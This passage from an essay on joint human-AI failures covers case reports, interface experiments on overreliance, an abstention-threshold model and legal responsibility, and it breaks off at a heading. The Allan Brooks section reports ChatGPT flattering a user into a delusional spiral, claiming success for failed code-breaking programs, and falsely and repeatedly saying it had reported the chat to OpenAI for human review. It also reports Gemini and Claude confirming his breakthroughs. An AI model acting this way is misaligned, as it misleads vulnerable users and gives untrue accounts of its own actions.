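Medical case reports usually describe the harm in more detail than the conversation that preceded it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide. Too much bromide causes *bromism*, a syndrome that can include paranoia and hallucinations. It was better known when doctors used bromides as sedatives.

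*After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* describes a man who had read about the dangers of too much table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove it from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and came away believing that he could use sodium bromide instead. He bought some online and used it for three months, then arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. The bromide was poisoning him. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of it per liter, more than 230 times the upper end of the healthy range (7.3).

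The doctors never obtained his chat logs, so what ChatGPT told him is unknown. They could only guess which version he had used. He described the conversation during his hospital stay, after treatment had brought his psychosis under control.

Bromide is a reasonable answer to some questions about replacing chloride. Hot-tub owners, for example, can disinfect the water with bromine instead of chlorine. If the man asked for a chemical substitute without mentioning food, the chatbot may have given an answer that was true for other purposes, and the missing context made it dangerous. If he said he wanted to eat it, the chatbot made a much worse mistake on its own. The first possibility would be an example of a user's incomplete question leading to a misleading answer, but we can't tell from the case report which one happened.

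Either way, a pharmacist or doctor could easily have told him not to eat sodium bromide. He kept eating it until he was so ill that a hospital tested his blood, and he stayed there for three weeks.

Case reports tend to describe unusual patients, and newspapers then choose the most striking ones. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) complains that a *New York Post* headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" sensationalized a less dramatic article. The poisoning is well documented, but there is no good record of what ChatGPT advised.

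### Allan Brooks and the mathematics of time

Allan Brooks, by contrast, gave reporters his entire conversation history. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a 2025 *New York Times* investigation, covers the 300 hours that Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto, spent with ChatGPT over 21 days. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT produced more than a million. The reporters read hundreds of pages and used AI tools to search and summarize the rest.

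Brooks began by asking ChatGPT for a simple explanation of pi. He then remarked that current ways of modeling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". It later described his vague idea about mathematics and time as revolutionary. When Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy".

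He asked one chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. Because all the replies came from the same long conversation, together they may have given him little more evidence than the first.

Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote computer programs intended to break the encryption that protects online payments. When these made little progress, it claimed success anyway. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the work for the reporters, noticed that it mixed the technical and informal meanings of words. He called this a red flag for a mathematician, but Brooks didn't have the expertise to see it.

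At ChatGPT's urging, he then wrote to security experts and government agencies. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT said this was because his findings were so serious, which made the lack of outside confirmation seem like evidence for them. His friends didn't provide a check either, since several were drawn into the story.

Brooks finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini rated the chance that it was real as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT with this, and it conceded after a long exchange.

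The reporters later gave two other chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, short excerpts from the conversation and asked for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, whichever excerpt they were given. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs while encouraging him to eat. Gemini had rejected the theory when it came in a first message, but supported it when it came with a history of agreement. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly found that models that had accepted false statements after many repetitions corrected themselves in a new conversation.

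For a single case, this is unusually good evidence that a conversation can make a model's answers worse. It wasn't a controlled test, because Brooks's message to Gemini lacked the conversation history but also differed from the excerpts in other ways, and he may have used a different version.

ChatGPT's influence on Brooks is harder to isolate. He had no mathematical theory before the conversation, and his repeated doubts suggest that ChatGPT's reassurance mattered. But he was also sleeping little and using cannabis, though he denies that cannabis played a part. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, while Brooks's therapist did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional.

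Some of ChatGPT's claims could mislead an expert as well. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, studied the full chats. After Brooks realized what had happened, ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. Adler knew that ChatGPT couldn't do this, but the claims were so insistent that he began to wonder whether OpenAI had added the ability. He knew whom to ask, and OpenAI told him it hadn't.

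### Three hikers and eight hours of food

On August 29, 2026, three novice climbers set out for the summit of Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot volcano in California. The sheriff's office says they had relied heavily on Gemini for information about the route and what to pack. It says in CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta* that Gemini's advice was to bring far less food and water than they needed. FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* reports that they had also used YouTube and a smartphone app.

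The group left base camp at about 3 a.m. the next day with supplies for an eight-hour climb. At 1 p.m., after ten hours, they were still more than 3,000 feet below the summit. Rangers recommend turning back at noon. The climbers discussed it and went on. Two hours later, one group they met advised them to turn around and another encouraged them to continue. They reached the summit at 7 p.m.

On the way down, the phone they were using to navigate died and they strayed far off the route in the dark. One of them fell and injured a knee. They spent the night at about 11,000 feet without enough food, water or warm clothing, and rangers reached them the next morning.

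It is unclear how much the chatbot contributed. The official accounts include no transcript, so they don't show whether the eight-hour estimate came from Gemini or from the climbers. If the climbers supplied it, Gemini may have given a fair answer to a question based on a badly mistaken estimate. With better packing, the climbers would have had a less miserable night, but they would not have turned around at noon or stayed on the route.

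Officials also differ in how much they blame the advice. The sheriff's office called reliance on Gemini "a critical misstep". Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, told Jefferson Public Radio (*Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue*, 2026) that "it wasn't terrible information" and that the group had made bad decisions on the mountain. He also thought AI could give inexperienced hikers too much confidence. If that affected the group's decision to continue, it would be amplification. The climbers said they had relied too much on AI instead of their own critical thinking, though people looking back on a bad decision can't always tell what caused it.

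Hikers also got lost there without chatbots. RCNS's *Three hikers rescued after cold night lost on Mount Shasta* (2020) describes a rescue near the same trailhead, and KOBI, apparently reporting on the same incident, says the hikers had Googled a faster way down. The U.S. Forest Service (2025) recorded two deaths in 2025 on the same route, Clear Creek, and warns that poor weather and visibility can lead climbers off course. Those deaths came before the first year in which Meyers saw incidents involving AI.

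He has seen three such cases in 2026: the rescue, a visitor who had printed a very bad AI-generated map, and another who was camping in a prohibited area because ChatGPT had said she could. Nobody counts the visitors who ask a chatbot about Mount Shasta and return safely, so the rate of such cases is unknown.

An earlier incident gives slightly more evidence about how users contribute to these errors. In 2025, two hikers near Vancouver walked into spring snow in flat-soled sneakers after consulting ChatGPT and Google Maps. Landymore reports in *AI Chatbots Are Putting Clueless Hikers in Danger* that the leader of the rescue team later tried ChatGPT and found that a "good input" greatly improved the answers. His test was informal, but it is plausible that inexperienced hikers would struggle to write such an input, because those who don't know that snow can last into spring have little reason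 to ask about it.

### When a chatbot helps an amateur

Like Brooks, Liam Price had no formal training in mathematics and was exploring it with ChatGPT. He hadn't attended university. *Nature* reports that in 2026 he used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem #1196, one of more than a thousand puzzles collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solution's approach surprised specialists.

In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the Stanford mathematician Jared Lichtman calls the raw proof "quite poor" and says that an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao, the mathematician who had found no merit in Brooks's formulas, shortened the proof and brought out its main idea.

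Price used ChatGPT about a year after Brooks did, and a better model may explain much of the difference. But Price also started with a precise problem that other people had already defined, so an expert could tell whether he had solved it. Brooks's theory had no such test, and most of the experts he contacted never replied. Price didn't need to know enough to check the proof himself, because other people supplied the knowledge he lacked.

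Lay users have also had more practical successes. In *AI And Pro Se Litigation*, a law firm article, Elam (2025) notes that people without lawyers have used AI to prevent evictions and defend themselves against debt collectors. Elam mostly warns other lawyers about the trouble chatbot-assisted opponents cause, so he has little reason to exaggerate these benefits.

Successes like these seldom leave a record. Charlotin's database doesn't list tenants whose citations were all real, and doctors don't write case reports about patients who got good advice about salt. Price's success made the news only because it was extraordinary.

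### Counting conversations

The collections of failures are too selective to show how common joint failures are. Nolan reports an estimate of at least 17 known cases in which people fell into delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots. ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one in a million had a similar experience, there would be about 700 cases, most of them unknown to reporters. Brooks's case became public because he posted about it on Reddit, where the *Times* found him.

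Samples of ordinary conversations avoid some of this selection. Currier (2025) quotes a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. More than one in ten involved abstract discussion, such as users' ideas for breakthrough medical treatments or their beliefs about the nature of reality. Conversations like the one Brooks started are evidently not rare, even if his outcome was. But the topic alone doesn't show whether the chatbot flattered the user or whether the user believed it.

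The health conversations that Paruchuri and colleagues collected show that the faulty inputs that worry experimenters occur in ordinary use. Mehta and colleagues analyzed logs only from users who had already been through a delusional spiral, so researchers can use the logs to study how a spiral develops but not to estimate how many users enter one.

Even a complete log usually doesn't record what the user decided to do. The accountant's log would contain a question about green beans and a confidently worded recipe, but it wouldn't show whether anyone filled the jars or looked up the boiling time in a canning guide. Someone reading only the logs could estimate how often the chatbot was wrong, but not how often users accepted its answers.

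Researchers can survey people about what they did after an AI system answered them and whether they checked the answer. But people may misremember or exaggerate how carefully they checked, and those who never learn that an answer they accepted was wrong will report that the advice was fine. Matching a sample of conversations to what the same people did afterward would give a better estimate, if someone who knew the subject also assessed the answers.

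## Experiments with interfaces that warn users or make them check

An interface can help users catch more of a model's errors without any change to the model. Designers have tried showing people how uncertain the model is, making them think before they accept an answer, giving them tools to check it, and teaching them in advance where the model tends to fail. Any of these can also make people reject correct answers, as a warning did in Li and colleagues' experiment. An experiment has to count rejections of correct and incorrect answers separately to show that people have become better at telling them apart.

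### Showing how uncertain the model is

People who can see that a model is unsure of an answer can check it or look elsewhere. But one answer may contain a dozen claims, and a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer doesn't show which of them are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They asked 192 American adults without medical jobs eight hard medical questions. Each question came with a prepared answer from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

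A control group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's uncertainty, shown either as a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a number for each reasoning step, or red shading behind the most uncertain words.

| Uncertainty display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 17.3% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 55.1% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
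| Each reasoning step | 51.9% | 18.0% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 57.3% | 11.4% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading the words raised overall agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the increase was similar for right and wrong answers. The shading therefore reduced underreliance but increased overreliance, possibly because shading a few words made the others look safe. The shading also reflected how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely a claim was to be true. A model may assign similar probabilities to "sore" and "painful" but a high probability to a wrong dose.

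The diagram made people check less. They followed links on about 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were still about as accurate as the control group, which suggests that the control group's extra checking did little good. People who don't know a subject can misread a good page. One participant reported checking carefully online and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

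The uncertainty scores were also poor. Villavicencio and colleagues kept overconfident scores because current models produce them. The three displays each calculated and drew uncertainty differently, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, shows how much a more informative signal could help. Its 184 participants tried 20 logic puzzles alone and then saw advice from a simulated AI, which was right on ten of them and expressed high, medium or low confidence. When right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points over their first answers. When the labels were reversed, it rose by only 2 points. People then gave in to wrong advice more often, but the much larger effect was that they ignored right advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

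Real confidence scores are unlikely to produce a 20-point gain. The helpful labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated", revealed whether the advice was right, and even a perfectly calibrated score of 75% can't do that. Each puzzle also had the same label for every participant, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap.

### What people take a confidence label to mean

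Hedged wording is an older way to express doubt. Villavicencio and colleagues describe earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar comparison in which people accepted fewer answers when the wording was hedged but were no more accurate. If both descriptions are correct, the hedge must also have led people to reject some right answers.

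Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared labels, percentages, hedged wording and sources on a much larger scale. They showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot of a conversation about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. They randomly assigned whether the answer was right and which indicator, if any, appeared with it.

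On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. They also rated answers with a high-confidence indicator at 3.77 and those with a low-confidence one at 3.62. The indicator therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, and its effect was about equal for right and wrong answers. A wrong answer marked high-confidence would look about as accurate as a right answer marked low-confidence. The wrong answer about the drug gave a maximum dose of 7,400 milligrams a day, about three times the maximum in the right answer.

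These effects were small, and participants were judging someone else's conversation rather than deciding what to do. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* similarly describes an experiment in which an AI's observed accuracy had a stronger effect on acceptance than its stated confidence. This result is reassuring for people who can see how often a system is right, but the accountant with the green beans has no way to see that.

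Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people about what "85% confident" would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to check it herself.

Programmers can make better use of such cues because they can run a highlighted line to see whether it works, while a patient can't safely test a highlighted dose. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish faster.

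### Making people stop and think

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step people must complete before continuing, designed to interrupt a quick judgment and start a slower one. Medicine and aviation used the idea first, in checklists and diagnostic "time-outs". In early experiments with AI advice, making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance, but people often disliked the most effective versions.

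*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared two exercises that make users think about different aspects of an AI system's plan. The 214 participants did writing tasks, such as analyzing a set of product reviews, for which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before judging whether the draft was ready, one group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, another said what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

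The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Adding the "what if" questions didn't reduce overreliance further and may have weakened the effect. Questions like these could also make people reject good drafts, so lower overreliance alone doesn't show that they judged the drafts better. In a separate study, 12 people tried both exercises and found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a company that chose between them by asking its users would probably pick the one that reduces overreliance less.

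These participants had the material they needed in front of them, so careful reading could expose a bad draft. The accountant has only a recipe. Asking what the recipe assumes might turn up the assumption that boiling water is hot enough to make beans safe, which is easy to check. But someone who has never heard of botulism spores has little reason to think of that assumption. The chatbot could list the assumptions, but then the accountant would be relying on the model that made the mistake to find it.

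Requiring extra effort from users may achieve little on its own. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One showed its reply only while the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys, and another hid its reply after 15 seconds. A third gave one sentence at a time, a fourth answered only with questions, a fifth required prompts of at least 20 words, and the sixth made users draft their own response first.

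All six obstacles increased workload and the time people took, though participants also felt more ownership of what they had written. People adapted how they worked to the obstacles, and the same obstacle could help one person and hinder another. Chen and Gero didn't measure how often people accepted wrong answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether the obstacles prevent errors.

The 20-word minimum affects the user's question as well as how the user treats the answer. In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, it might have prompted people to mention more symptoms. But a word count doesn't help them work out which symptoms matter, and a long description can still leave out that the headache came on suddenly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using autocomplete to help people phrase their questions, and this could prompt them for a particular fact.

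Chen and Gero cite evidence that starting a task alone can improve critical thinking if people have enough time. But in their version, the user writes a draft first and the chatbot builds on it. This could give a flattering chatbot more misconceptions to agree with, as in Bo and colleagues' experiment. A user with a mistaken belief might do better to write it down privately and then ask the chatbot an open question.

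### Helping people check an answer

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style causes misplaced trust and whether a warning or a checking button reduces it. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was either more or less conversational, and it came with a small warning icon, a button that participants had to click to check the answer, an optional checking button, or no checking option.

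People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar argue that this happens because a conversational manner weakens people's usual belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments. Anderl and colleagues had found a similar effect, but partly by comparing a chatbot with an encyclopedia. Liao and Sundar compared two versions of a chatbot, which makes the effect of manner easier to isolate.

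Penn State's own article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), reports that the warning icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked to check the answer, and nearly half did so when given the option. Some of them may already have been suspicious, so the button might not explain the whole drop.

The experiment's larger gap is that every answer was false. A tool that made people doubt everything would have scored just as well as one that helped them identify errors, so we don't know how this tool affects underreliance. It is promising for people without subject knowledge because it does the checking for them. But they would then depend on the tool being right, and could judge its results no better than they could judge the chatbot's original answer.

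Links to sources leave more of the checking to the user. Warren and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on an AI system, though some overreliance remained. Sources can also reassure people who never open them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support. In interviews by CNTI, a research center that studies news and technology, people took the mere presence of linked sources as assurance that the information was accurate.

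CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* also reports that people tend to check an answer when it contradicts their assumptions or when the stakes are high. An accountant who believes that boiling preserves beans will see no contradiction in a recipe that says so. The belief that led the user to ask a bad question can also keep them from checking the answer. The high stakes might still prompt the accountant to check, but only if they know that badly canned beans can be deadly.

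A second chatbot could help because users can notice that two answers disagree without knowing the subject. Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time, and when the first is wrong, the second repeats its mistake half the time and is right the other half. They will disagree on 10% of questions, with each model wrong in half of those cases. A novice can't tell which to believe but has good reason to stop and ask someone. When the models agree, they will still be wrong about 5.6% of the time (5 ÷ 90), so a second answer helps much less than it would if they never made the same mistakes.

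A second chatbot's answer also depends on what the user tells it. Gemini rejected Allan Brooks's theory only when the prompt left out his long exchange with ChatGPT. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, comparing several chatbots was one of the least common ways to check an answer, as uncommon as asking the chatbot how confident it was.

### Teaching people where a model fails

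Instead of warning people about each answer, developers could teach them which kinds of question a model gets wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

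A pattern with high coverage accounts for many of the model's errors, and one with a high error ratio is a good reason to avoid the model. Stringham and colleagues looked for patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5, or at least one wrong answer for every two right ones.

Their experiment showed 20 people 20 multiple-choice questions, before and after a lesson on the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5, and asked only whether they would use the AI for each one. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when the model would fail. The average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations), and it was greater among people without graduate-level training in computer science (20 percentage points, against 11 for those with it).

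The lesson also made people's predictions worse on some subjects. The share of correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% for questions on general facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Participants seem to have applied the descriptions to the wrong questions. Applying a warning correctly can take some knowledge of the subject, since a person has to recognize what kind of question they are asking.

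Better predictions of when a model will fail don't necessarily lead to better answers. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people about GPT-3.5's failures in much the same way and found that they answered no more accurately when working with the model. Stringham and colleagues reused that study's questions and descriptions but did not measure the accuracy of people's answers again. They argue that this was the wrong test, because someone may correctly expect the model to fail and still be unable to answer the question alone.

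At an error ratio of 0.5, the model is right two-thirds of the time. A person who stops using it for those questions and answers them alone will do better only if they are right more often than that, which is unlikely for an under-qualified user. Not using the model can still prevent harm if the person leaves the question open or asks someone who knows.

Better models may also have fewer error patterns to teach users about. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five patterns above the threshold, covering 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%. A user who learned to avoid using GPT-4o for that kind of problem would still get no warning about nearly nine in ten of its errors.

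The study had no comparison group that went without the lesson, and everyone saw the same questions twice, so practice may explain some of the gains. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried recruiting people online, but even after they rewrote the instructions, only two of six participants seemed to have understood the task. A lesson for the general public would have to be much simpler.

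### When a system should decline to answer

All of these designs leave the wrong answer on the screen. A system could instead abstain or refer the user to a person, if it had a rule for deciding when. Let *p* be the probability that its answer is right, *B* the benefit of a right answer, *H* the harm when someone acts on a wrong one, and *d* the user's detection rate. Assume that the user accepts right answers, that caught errors cost nothing, and that abstaining brings neither benefit nor harm. Answering is then worthwhile if

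pB > (1 − p)(1 − d)H

which rearranges to

p > (1 − d)H ÷ [B + (1 − d)H]

This is the threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed for scoring models, L ÷ (1 + L), except that the penalty L now depends on the user. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good (B = 1, H = 10), the thresholds are:

| Share of errors the user catches | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
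|---|---|
| 0% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.33 |

Suppose the system has an answer that is 80% likely to be right. Giving it to the user who catches 80% of errors has an expected value of 0.8 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 10), or +0.4, so it helps that user on average. For the user who catches 10%, the expected value is 0.8 − (0.2 × 0.9 × 10), or −1, so the same answer does harm on average.

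At *p* = 0.8, that answer is worth giving only if the user catches more than 60% of errors, so a checking tool that raised the detection rate from 10% to 70% would be enough. The system could also try to raise *p* by asking the user a question, such as whether a headache came on suddenly.

Neither remedy may be enough for the accountant, because the potential harm is so great. If a batch of poisonous beans is 1,000 times as bad as a good batch is good, and the accountant catches 10% of errors, the chatbot needs to be about 99.9% certain before it answers. If it is less certain, it should refer the accountant to a tested canning guide or a food-safety adviser.

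The rule also depends on what happens after the system abstains. If it can refer the user to a person whose help is worth 0.5 on the same scale, the threshold for someone who catches 10% of errors rises from 0.90 to 0.95. If the user would otherwise rely on something worse, such as a neighbor's bad advice with an expected value of −0.5, the threshold falls to 0.85. A referral to a doctor is worth little to someone who can't afford the visit or would have to wait a month for it.

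### How an overstated probability defeats the rule

The system has to estimate *p*. Suppose it estimates a 95% chance of being right when the true figure is 75%, and the user catches 10% of errors. The estimated value of the answer is 0.95 − (0.05 × 0.9 × 10), or +0.5, so the rule favors answering. The true value is 0.75 − (0.25 × 0.9 × 10), or −1.5.

With a user who catches 80% of errors, the same overstatement doesn't change the decision, because the true value of answering is still positive, at 0.75 − (0.25 × 0.2 × 10) = +0.25. An overconfident system therefore makes its most harmful mistakes with the people least able to notice them. If it always overstated *p* by ten percentage points, it could safely answer the less knowledgeable user only when its stated *p* reached 100%.

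Overstated confidence can do further damage if the user sees the confidence score. In Li and colleagues' experiment, inflated scores raised acceptance of wrong advice from 28.2% to 41.3%. With the same benefit and harm as before, this raises the threshold for an answer's probability of being right from 0.74 to 0.81. The system's overconfidence thus amplifies the user's errors, because users detect fewer wrong answers. Each answer then needs a better chance of being right, while the system is overestimating that chance.

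A system that understates *p* withholds answers that would have helped. Developers can correct a consistent overstatement by comparing past estimates with results, but the size of the error varies with the model and the difficulty of the question. A correction that works for film trivia may be far too small for questions about canning.

### Estimating what a user would catch

A system would also have to estimate *d*. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people use a computer. Their 77 participants used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarize an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave answers with planted errors and defended those errors. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses, copying, pasting and pauses of more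 than three seconds.

An algorithm grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers compared them with how far the planted errors had affected people's work. They identified five patterns:

- In trip planning, people who overrelied copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who didn't did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- People who overrelied less often began by reading the task closely, before turning to the chatbot.
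- In the ranking task, people who overrelied went back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once and then worked alone.
- In the summary, people who overrelied scrolled quickly and pasted long passages, while others made small corrections in particular places.
- Some people hesitated before asking the chatbot a question but accepted its answer anyway.

Most of these signs appeared in only one of the three tasks, so they may not carry over to a conversation about a lease or a rash. They are also correlations, and they measure how heavily people use a chatbot more directly than how well they detect its errors. An expert who sees at a glance that an answer is right may paste it as quickly as a novice who can't tell.

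A system can measure a detection rate only on answers known to be wrong. Liu and colleagues planted the errors themselves, but a public chatbot can't honestly give people false answers to see who notices. It could instead count how many users objected to answers later found to be wrong. However, conversation records seldom show what people decided, since someone may reject an answer without saying so, or object to it and then follow it.

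A rough estimate of the share of errors a user catches may be good enough for most users. The threshold falls only from 0.91 to 0.83 as the detection rate rises from zero to 50%. A system could therefore assume that users catch no errors and still make nearly the right decision for most under-qualified users, without monitoring them. Users who would catch most errors would be worse off. Someone who catches 80% would miss out on answers with a 67% to 91% chance of being right, unless they could tell the system about their expertise. Some users would overstate their expertise, and others would be mistaken about it, like the tutors who judged praise no better than the public did.

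### Objections to answering some people and not others

People may reasonably resent a chatbot that withholds an answer it would give to someone else. They might want the answer as one opinion among several, or have no intention of acting on it. The chatbot could also misjudge their ability for unfair reasons. If it treats short messages and spelling mistakes as signs of ignorance, it will give less help to people writing in a second language, whatever they know about the subject. Offering everyone the same choice, such as a referral first and the uncertain answer on request, would be less condescending. But people who can't judge the answer would then have to decide whether to request it.

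The monitoring also raises a privacy problem. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study had agreed to install an extension that recorded their activity on the chatbot's page and the page where they did the task. A commercial version would need similar access to see whether people edited what they copied, and could build a record of how easily each person is misled. Advertisers and fraudsters would find that record valuable. Analyzing the activity on the user's own device and deleting it afterward would reduce the risk, but users would have to trust the company to do so.

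Abstaining also withholds right answers. Suppose a system has 100 answers, each with an 85% chance of being right, and its users catch 10% of errors. By abstaining, it withholds 85 right answers on average to prevent 13.5 uncaught errors. If each right answer has a value of 1 and each uncaught error does a harm of 10, abstaining is worthwhile, because it prevents 135 units of harm and gives up 85 units of value. If the true harm per error is only 5, the errors would have done 67.5 units of harm, and the system should have answered. The developer has to guess the harm per uncaught error, *H*, and a company that fears lawsuits more than disappointed users has a reason to guess high.

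### What chatbots do now

The products that most people use rely on much simpler measures. Villavicencio and colleagues report that the major platforms warn users that the system can make mistakes and tell them to double-check. According to Warren and colleagues, citations and links have become common in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but they sometimes misrepresent a source or point to one that doesn't exist. OpenAI says that its newer models ask more follow-up questions about health.

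A general warning is a weak version of the uncertainty displays in these experiments, because it applies to every answer and doesn't show which ones to check. The closest equivalent in Liao and Sundar's experiment, a warning icon, did not reduce trust by itself. Links are more useful to people who open them and can understand what they find.

In Warren and colleagues' survey, 94.7% of users said they checked chatbot answers some but not all of the time, and only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did. About 10% thought chatbots gave them a great deal of the information they needed to judge an answer. Someone who got the wrong canning time from one of these products would see the same general warning as someone who got the right one.

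## How law and ethics divide responsibility

Suppose someone falls ill after eating the accountant's beans. The chatbot's developer can point to the on-screen warning to double-check, and the accountant can point to a recipe that contained no caveats. Both are right, so somebody has to decide whose failure matters more and who pays.

The usual legal test for causation is whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. A joint failure needs both a wrong output and a user who did not correct it, so both always count as causes, and the test doesn't help much in dividing responsibility for the illness. Law and ethics divide it mainly on four other grounds: who could foresee the harm, who could have prevented it most easily, who profits, and who claimed to be competent.

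### Foresight and the cost of prevention

A developer can measure roughly how often its model is wrong, and can read published experiments on how often people follow wrong answers. It can therefore foresee that some answers will hurt people, but not which ones. The accountant knows exactly who will eat the beans but has no idea that they are dangerous. Foreseeing harm only as a statistic may be enough to make the developer responsible. Few people would excuse a carmaker that knew one brake in ten thousand would fail just because it couldn't say whose.

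The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to avoid it. A check is worth making if

cost of the check < model's error rate × chance that the check finds the error × harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of a chatbot's legal citations are false, that looking citations up catches 95% of the false ones, and that each false citation left uncaught does $10,000 of harm. Looking up a citation then prevents $475 of harm on average (0.05 × 0.95 × $10,000) and costs perhaps $10 of a lawyer's time. The developer might do it for less. If a tool that looks up every citation costs $2 million a year and users ask for ten million citations in that time, each lookup costs 20 cents.

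The accountant can easily reread the recipe, but that won't reveal the error. A canning guide would expose it in five minutes, but the accountant has no reason to open one. The developer could check canning times against official guides for all users. It can't look up whether a user's headache came on suddenly, though its chatbot can ask. So the developer can often prevent an error most easily when the relevant fact is recorded somewhere, and the user often can when only the user knows the fact and understands that it matters.

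### The case against each party

The argument for holding users responsible is strong when they understood the risk. Users control the final decision. They chose to ask a chatbot and to act on the answer, they know what is at stake, and they saw a warning that it could be wrong. Treating them as unable to decide for themselves is also condescending. The argument is weaker for the accountant, who chose to follow a recipe without knowing that it risked botulism.

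The case for holding developers responsible is that they choose the training methods, including any that reward guessing, and decide how confident the answers sound. They also earn money from the product and can spread the cost of its errors over millions of customers through prices or insurance, whereas an injured user bears the whole loss. The main objection is that developers don't collect the full value of right answers, so if they had to pay for every wrong one, they might withhold a lot of useful advice, including advice to tenants who can't afford a lawyer. Users can also cause errors by leaving out facts, but developers can foresee this.

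A deploying organization, such as an airline that puts a chatbot on its website, has less excuse for errors than either the developer or the user. It chose the task, knows who will ask, and usually has the right answers in its own files. An airline can test its chatbot's answers about its own fares far more easily than a developer can test a model's answers on all of medicine and law. If the airline can't inspect the model, or the developer may change it without notice, that's a good reason for the airline to seek money from the developer, but not for leaving the passenger with the loss. When someone uses ChatGPT directly, OpenAI is both the developer and the deploying organization.

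### The moral crumple zone

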